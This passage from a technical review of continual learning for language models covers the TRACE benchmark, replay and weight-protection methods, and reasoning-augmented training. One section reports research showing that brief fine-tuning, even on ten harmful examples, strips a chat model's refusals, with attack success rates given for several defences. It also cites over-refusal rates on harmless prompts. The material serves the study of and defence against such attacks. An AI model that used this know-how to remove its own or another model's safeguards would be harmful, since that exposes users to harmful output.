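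The template made a similarly large difference. According to Lyu and colleagues, Qi's team used the Alpaca format inside chat markers. That format led to a rate of 46.42% on DirectHarm4, compared with 11.00% for the minimal chat format, so some of the erosion in Qi's results may depend on the template. The GSM8K runs used a learning rate of 0.0001 for six epochs. SeqFT's learning rate in TRACE was much lower, so the effects may not be the same size there.

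Models often retained more of their refusal behaviour when the test template differed from the training template. Leaving the safety prompt out during training and adding it afterwards worked best. Training with the minimal chat format and testing with Meta's safety prompt gave 1.08% on DirectHarm4. GSM8K accuracy was 30.00%, compared with 33.39% when the minimal format was used for both training and testing, and 20.32% before fine-tuning.

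Every TRACE task has its own fixed instruction, such as "Solve the following math problem." CoNa's requests for hateful speech look quite different from those instructions, which may have helped the model keep refusing. A harmful request in the format of a training task would be a harder test. Wang and colleagues list the task instructions but not the chat template around the CoNa prompts, so the size of the mismatch is unclear.

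### Replaying refusals

Replay in TRACE used old task data and LIMA's helpful answers, so it did little to rehearse refusals. Alssum and colleagues instead treated safety training as the first task in a sequence and kept some of its examples for use during the second. The number of stored examples equalled 5% of the new task's data, or 250 for GSM8K. These are the attack success rates after training on harmless data:

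| Method | GSM8K | SST2 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

All three alternatives use the stored examples. Dark Experience Replay also stores the safe model's raw output scores for each example, then penalizes the squared difference between those scores and the new model's. A-GEM compares the weight change that would improve performance on the new task with the one that would improve performance on the safety examples. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part from the new task's change. Refresh Learning trains on the stored examples alongside the new ones and adds a small unlearning step to each update.

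Task performance usually fell only slightly. Dark Experience Replay scored 22.0% on GSM8K, against 24.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, but Refresh Learning lost 8.1 points on SST2. Elastic Weight Consolidation, which stores no examples and penalizes changes to important weights, left the GSM8K attack success rate at 44.8%, so rehearsing stored examples seems to explain much of the improvement in safety. But Learning without Forgetting, which keeps the model's internal representations close to the safe model's, reached 2.7% without any stored data.

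Earlier attempts at mixing in safety data were less successful. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, adding 500 safety examples lowered the harmfulness rate only from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 lowered it only to 22.1%. How closely the safety examples match the task data may partly explain this. Eiras and colleagues rewrote their safety examples in the format of the user's data and got attack success rates below 1% on datasets built to weaken refusals. Existing ways of mixing in safety data left rates of 5% to 84% on those datasets.

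A developer who replays refusals also needs to test on kinds of requests that the replayed examples don't cover. Lyu and colleagues found that mixing safety examples into the training data brought attack success almost to zero on test prompts of a similar style. They then wrote 100 prompts that combined harmful requests with GSM8K-style problems. The original model refused nearly all of them, but after GSM8K training the attack success rate was high, even when the training data included safety examples.

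### Whether fine-tuning erases refusals

Zheng and colleagues, who proposed the idea of spurious forgetting, also applied it to safety. They fine-tuned a model briefly until it stopped refusing, then trained it on ten examples of refusing. Its refusal rate returned to about 99%.

Ten examples can't teach a model to recognize the full range of harmful requests, so the model most likely still recognized them and had only stopped acting on this. That suggests the brief fine-tuning had masked its safety training without erasing it. The eight tasks in TRACE involve far more training, so this may not hold there.

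Users are still at risk while a model's safety behavior is masked. Easy recovery also suggests that refusals depend on a fairly shallow change in the model, which is easy to undo. Qi and colleagues raised LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten harmful training examples and five updates to its weights.

A high refusal rate can also mean that a model refuses too much. Alssum and colleagues checked for this with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, after fine-tuning on GSM8K data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. The ordinary fine-tuned model refused only 1.3% of the harmless prompts but had an attack success rate of 76.7%. Dark Experience Replay cut attack success to 2.3%, but the model then refused 14.4% of the harmless prompts. Learning without Forgetting cut attack success to 2.7%, and the model refused only 3.0% of the harmless prompts. But when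 harmful examples made up a fifth of the data, its attack success rate rose to 55.6%, while the rate for Dark Experience Replay rose only to 3.5%.

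## Choosing a training method: reasoning-augmented training and later alternatives

Wang and colleagues found that reasoning scores rose only after training on ScienceQA, the one task with explanations in its training answers. They suspected that written reasoning protects a model's ability to reason, so they added it to all eight tasks, a method they called Reasoning-augmented Continual Learning (RCL).

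### How RCL works

Domain experts wrote a prompt for each task, and the team worked out the reasoning for three examples per task by hand. GPT-4 used these prompts and examples to write reasoning for every training example. The team checked GPT-4's output against the correct answers, and human reviewers approved 94 of a sample of 100. The team then trained the model on the expanded examples, one task after another, with no other protection against forgetting. The main RCL run used 4,000 examples, so at that approval rate, reviewers would have rejected the reasoning in about 240 of them.

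RCL adds "Give your reasoning first, and then the answer" to the arithmetic prompt "Solve the following math problem." For the parking lot with 48 wheels, an RCL answer would state that each car has four wheels and divide 48 by 4 before giving the answer, 12.

ScienceQA's ordinary prompt asks for the answer before the explanation, so the explanation can't help the model find the answer. RCL reverses that order. The original observation is therefore some evidence for training on explanations, but not for reasoning before answering.

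Py150 is the only task in RCL where the answer comes before the reasoning, which may explain a temporary collapse in the FOMC score. The score fell from 0.476 to 0.002 after Py150, then rose to 0.563 after ScienceQA, where the reasoning comes first again. Under SeqFT, the same collapse came after ScienceQA. RCL may have moved the answer-format problem to a different point in the sequence without solving it. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues don't describe how they extracted final answers from RCL's longer outputs.

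### RCL's results

The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. O-LoRA gives each task its own low-rank matrices and keeps them orthogonal to those of earlier tasks to reduce interference. Progressive Prompts learns a short string of artificial prompt tokens for each task. The table adds the minus signs that Wang and colleagues leave out of these BWT figures.

| Method | Examples per task | OP | BWT |
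|---|---|---|---|
| SeqFT | 500 | 23.0 | −19 |
| SeqFT, five epochs per task | 500 | 39.1 | – |
| O-LoRA | 500 | 41.3 | −6.2 |
| Progressive Prompts | 500 | 46.2 | −2.3 |
| RCL | 500 | 46.6 | −13.5 |
| SeqFT | 5,000 | 48.7 | −8.3 |

RCL scored 46.6, about twice SeqFT's 23.0 on the same number of examples, and came close to SeqFT with ten times as many. But the 23.0 baseline is weak. It includes scores of zero on FOMC and NumGLUE-ds, and training for five epochs on plain examples reached 39.1, only 7.5 points below RCL. Wang and colleagues say RCL used the same settings as the baselines, but they don't give the number of epochs for this comparison, so it's unclear which baseline is fairer.

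The near-tie with the 5,000-example run also depends on NumGLUE-cm, which has a very small test set. RCL scored 46.9 on that task, compared with 27.2 for SeqFT. On the other seven tasks, RCL averaged 46.6 and SeqFT 51.8.

RCL looks even weaker as a remedy for forgetting. It forgot less than SeqFT did on 500 examples, but more than SeqFT did on 5,000. Progressive Prompts reached almost the same OP with much less forgetting and no written reasoning, although it adds a new prompt for every task.

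Some of RCL's benefit may come from learning the tasks better in the first place. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on all eight tasks at once, adding reasoning raised the average from 52.3 to 58.2. Joint training has no earlier tasks to forget, so better retention can't explain the gain. About 70% of the gain came from NumGLUE-cm.

RCL's leads on GSM8K of 12.7 points over SeqFT and 13.2 points over replay are consistent with each other only if the comparison is with the main 5,000-example runs. That would put RCL at about 16.2, down more than a third from the original model's 26.08. RCL was also trained on only 500 examples per task, a tenth as many as SeqFT and replay, and Wang and colleagues expect less training to do less damage. They don't report a GSM8K score for SeqFT on 500 examples without reasoning, which would help separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of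 using less data.

In the instruction-following comparison with the original model, RCL won 20%, tied 30% and lost 50%, while SeqFT won 12% and lost 58%. GPT-4 judged the answers and had also written RCL's training text, so it may have favored answers in a style like its own.

RCL makes the training answers longer, adds reasoning to them, and uses a much stronger model to write them. Wang and colleagues ran no control that separates the effects of these changes, such as training on reasoning the smaller model wrote itself. They also report no safety results for RCL.

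### How researchers have used TRACE

The survey *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) adopted TRACE's three deltas as measures of "cross-stage forgetting", in which a later stage of training erodes what a model gained in an earlier one. It lists TRACE among benchmarks for continual pretraining, which is an odd fit because TRACE's training data consists of prompts with target answers.

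Most later papers use TRACE to test new training methods, and they tend to keep its eight tasks but omit some or all of the deltas. Chen and colleagues call the benchmark "widely adopted" and, like the survey, cite it as a preprint.

### Protecting attention patterns and weights

An early example is *SEEKR* (2024), which grew out of an experiment with models trained on TRACE. At test time, the researchers replaced the final model's attention weights with those of a copy saved after an older task. Attention weights set how much the model draws on each part of the text. The replacement improved the final model's performance on the older task, so some of the forgetting came from changes in attention.

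*Analytic Subspace Routing* describes SEEKR as a method that selects attention heads, the units that compute attention weights, by how prone they are to forgetting and how much the task depends on them. SEEKR then trains the model to reproduce those heads' earlier attention patterns on stored examples. This reduces the amount of stored data needed, but full fine-tuning still takes a lot of computation.

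Adaptive SVD, the method of Nayak and colleagues, limits changes to the weights themselves. Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a number for its strength. The method assumes that the strong directions hold existing knowledge and the weak ones have room for new tasks. If G is the gradient, which sets the direction of the next weight update, and the columns of U and V are the protected output and input directions, the method replaces G with:

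G′ = G − U Uᵀ G V Vᵀ

This projection removes the part of the update that would change how protected inputs map to protected outputs. More important layers get more protection, and the published settings protect 80% of the directions in a layer of average importance. In a test on five classification tasks, dropping the projection cut accuracy from 79.6% to 31.2%.

Nayak and colleagues report average scores on TRACE of 48.4 for adaptive SVD and 23.0 for SeqFT. But 23.0 matches SeqFT's score with 500 training examples, and they say they kept TRACE's original number of examples. The appropriate baseline is therefore SeqFT's score with the original number, 48.7, which adaptive SVD doesn't beat.

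Adaptive SVD's BWT is also hard to interpret. Nayak and colleagues list +7.1 for adaptive SVD and +6.2 for O-LoRA, but the O-LoRA figure apparently comes from the 2023 table that omits minus signs. A gain of 7.1 points would be remarkable, since replay gained only 2.6 on the same model. If the 7.1 is also a loss, adaptive SVD forgot slightly more than O-LoRA.

Adaptive SVD's results outside the eight tasks are more encouraging. Its average score on the six general tests fell by only 0.6, and it won 24% of the instruction-following comparisons and lost 20%. But its GSM8K score fell from 26.1 to 7.7, well below RCL's implied 16.2. This weakly favors RCL, since protecting the weights did not preserve mathematical ability when the training answers stayed short, but the difference in training data could also explain the gap.

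### Replaying the model's own answers

On-Policy Replay, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, replaces the reference answers in the replay data with the model's own answers. After each task, the model answers prompts from earlier tasks. A scorer ranks the answers, and the best ones join the training data for the next task. One version scores answers with the task's own metric. The other needs no answer key because it uses the average log-probability the model assigns to the tokens in its answer.

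The method is based on the idea that a model forgets less when its responses to old prompts change less. The model's own good answers are already likely under its current weights, so training on them should move it back toward its earlier behavior.

With a replay budget of 1%, the version that uses task metrics beat ordinary replay on all three models tested. However, the stated averages don't always match the scores on the eight tasks. Recalculating them shrinks the lead:

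| Model | Stated OP (replay / On-Policy Replay) | Stated lead | Lead from task scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.57 / 65.45 | 2.88 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.89 / 68.10 | 2.21 | 2.09 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.33 / 61.89 | 3.56 | 0.93 |

Each result is an average over three random seeds, but that can't explain the mismatch, because averaging over seeds first or tasks first gives the same mean.

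For the version that needs no answer key, all eight Qwen3-8B scores are exactly 2.58 points higher than the corresponding Qwen2.5 scores. Separate training runs on two models would almost never produce that pattern. At least one set of scores is probably wrong, so the Qwen3 results shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

With a 10% budget, ordinary replay had a slightly higher OP on Qwen2.5 (66.08 against 65.92), while On-Policy Replay had less forgetting (a BWT of −0.65 against −1.37). A developer who can keep a tenth of the old data therefore has little to gain in task performance from the more complicated method. On-Policy Replay also depends on selecting good answers. When Chen and colleagues replayed the model's lowest-scoring answers instead, BWT fell to −3.47, worse than with ordinary replay.

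### Protecting features inside the model

*From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, June 2026) proposed protecting a model's internal features. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A single weight usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so protecting features, which more often correspond to one concept each, should interfere less with new learning than protecting weights would.

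The training loss has three parts:

L = L(task) + β × L(protect) + α × L(guide)

The first term is the ordinary loss on the new task. The second penalizes too much change in any feature, and the third penalizes too little change in the features the new task uses. The numbers α and β set the strength of the two penalties.

In the replay version, the protect term compares each feature's current value on stored examples from an earlier task with its value when the model finished learning that task. Changes of up to one standard deviation incur no penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with the square of the excess. This version keeps 200 examples per task, along with about 1.4 GB of internal activity. Another version stores no old data and protects the features that the current task doesn't use.

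These are the TRACE results for Gemma-2 9B, as averages over three runs:

| Method | OP | BWT |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected sequential LoRA | 37.9 | −18.5 |
| Feature protection, no stored data | 53.9 | −4.1 |
| Ordinary replay, 10% | 54.2 | −3.6 |
| Feature protection with replay | 55.9 | −1.2 |
| SAE-FD | 56.5 | −2.5 |
| O-LoRA | 62.7 | −2.1 |

Feature protection with replay beat ordinary replay by 1.7 points. The standard deviations across runs were 0.9 and 1.4 points, so three runs are only modest evidence of a real difference. O-LoRA did best by a wide margin, mainly because it learned each new task better, but it adds parameters with every task. Its advantage almost disappeared on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it scored 60.2, compared with 60.1 for feature protection with replay and 59.7 for SAE-FD.

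### Whether the later methods test RCL's idea

None of these four methods tests whether written reasoning reduces forgetting. SEEKR, adaptive SVD and feature protection don't change the training answers, so a developer could in principle combine any of them with RCL.

On-Policy Replay is the most relevant, because it suggests another reason why RCL might work. Chat models usually write in full sentences, so an explanation may be closer than a bare letter or number to what the model would have written. Training on explanations might therefore change the model less. If this is right, the model's own correct reasoning should work at least as well as GPT-4's. Chen and colleagues replay the model's own answers to old prompts, but they don't add reasoning to the new tasks or include RCL in their comparison.

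### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

On-Policy Replay scored 65.5 on Qwen2.5, and feature protection scored 55.9 on Gemma-2. These scores are not directly comparable because the unprotected models in the two studies already differed by 17 points, at 55.0 and 37.9.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare even when the model is the same. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unprotected sequential training scored 50.8 in Chen and colleagues' study and 55.6 in Ning and colleagues' study. That 4.8-point gap is slightly larger than the best method's 4.6-point lead over unprotected training in Ning's study. Chen's team updated all the weights, while Ning's used LoRA with a learning rate ten times as high. The teams also scored 20Minuten differently, Chen's with SARI and Ning's with ROUGE-L. Some other papers use smaller test sets, which makes their scores noisier.

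Replay budgets are also hard to compare because papers define them differently. Ning and colleagues use 10% to mean a tenth of each earlier task's data, or up to 3,500 old examples by the eighth task. Chen and colleagues define the On-Policy Replay budget as a share of the new task's data, divided among all the earlier tasks, so 10% is 500 examples in total. But they describe their ordinary replay baseline as using a share of each earlier task's data. If both descriptions are accurate, On-Policy Replay achieved its results with much less replay data than the baseline.

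OP also leaves out much of what TRACE was designed to measure. Chen and colleagues report only OP and BWT, and Ning and colleagues' four main measures all come from scores on the training tasks, so neither set would reveal a loss of safety.

The most useful comparisons are therefore between methods within one study, and even those may not carry over to other tasks. Ning and colleagues also used MedCL, a sequence of ten biomedical tasks, on which feature protection with replay scored 62.0 and O-LoRA 50.9. O-LoRA scored higher than feature protection with replay on TRACE with the same model. MedCL scoring compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible labels, so extra words don't cause a correct choice to be marked wrong. Both the subject matter and the scoring differ from TRACE, so it's unclear which caused the reversal.

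### Benchmarks that measure learning from experience

The newer *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether an AI system gets better at a job as it gains experience. The system can learn by any means, including keeping notes or rereading its earlier work, so its weights don't have to change.

In one task, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns a higher reward for using fewer. A system that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries over time. Halfway through, the database changes, so the system also has to discard outdated knowledge. The other five tasks include software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks.

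A strong model might do well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues run each system with and without access to its earlier experience. They calculate the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

Gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

The best system in the June 2026 results was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt, which gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. Dedicated memory systems did no better than keeping the full history.

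This gain, unlike BWT, compares two versions of a system on the same problem. A positive gain shows that experience helped with that problem, but not whether a system that learned by updating its weights became worse at arithmetic or more willing to answer harmful requests. A developer who fine-tunes a model would still need to test for those losses separately.
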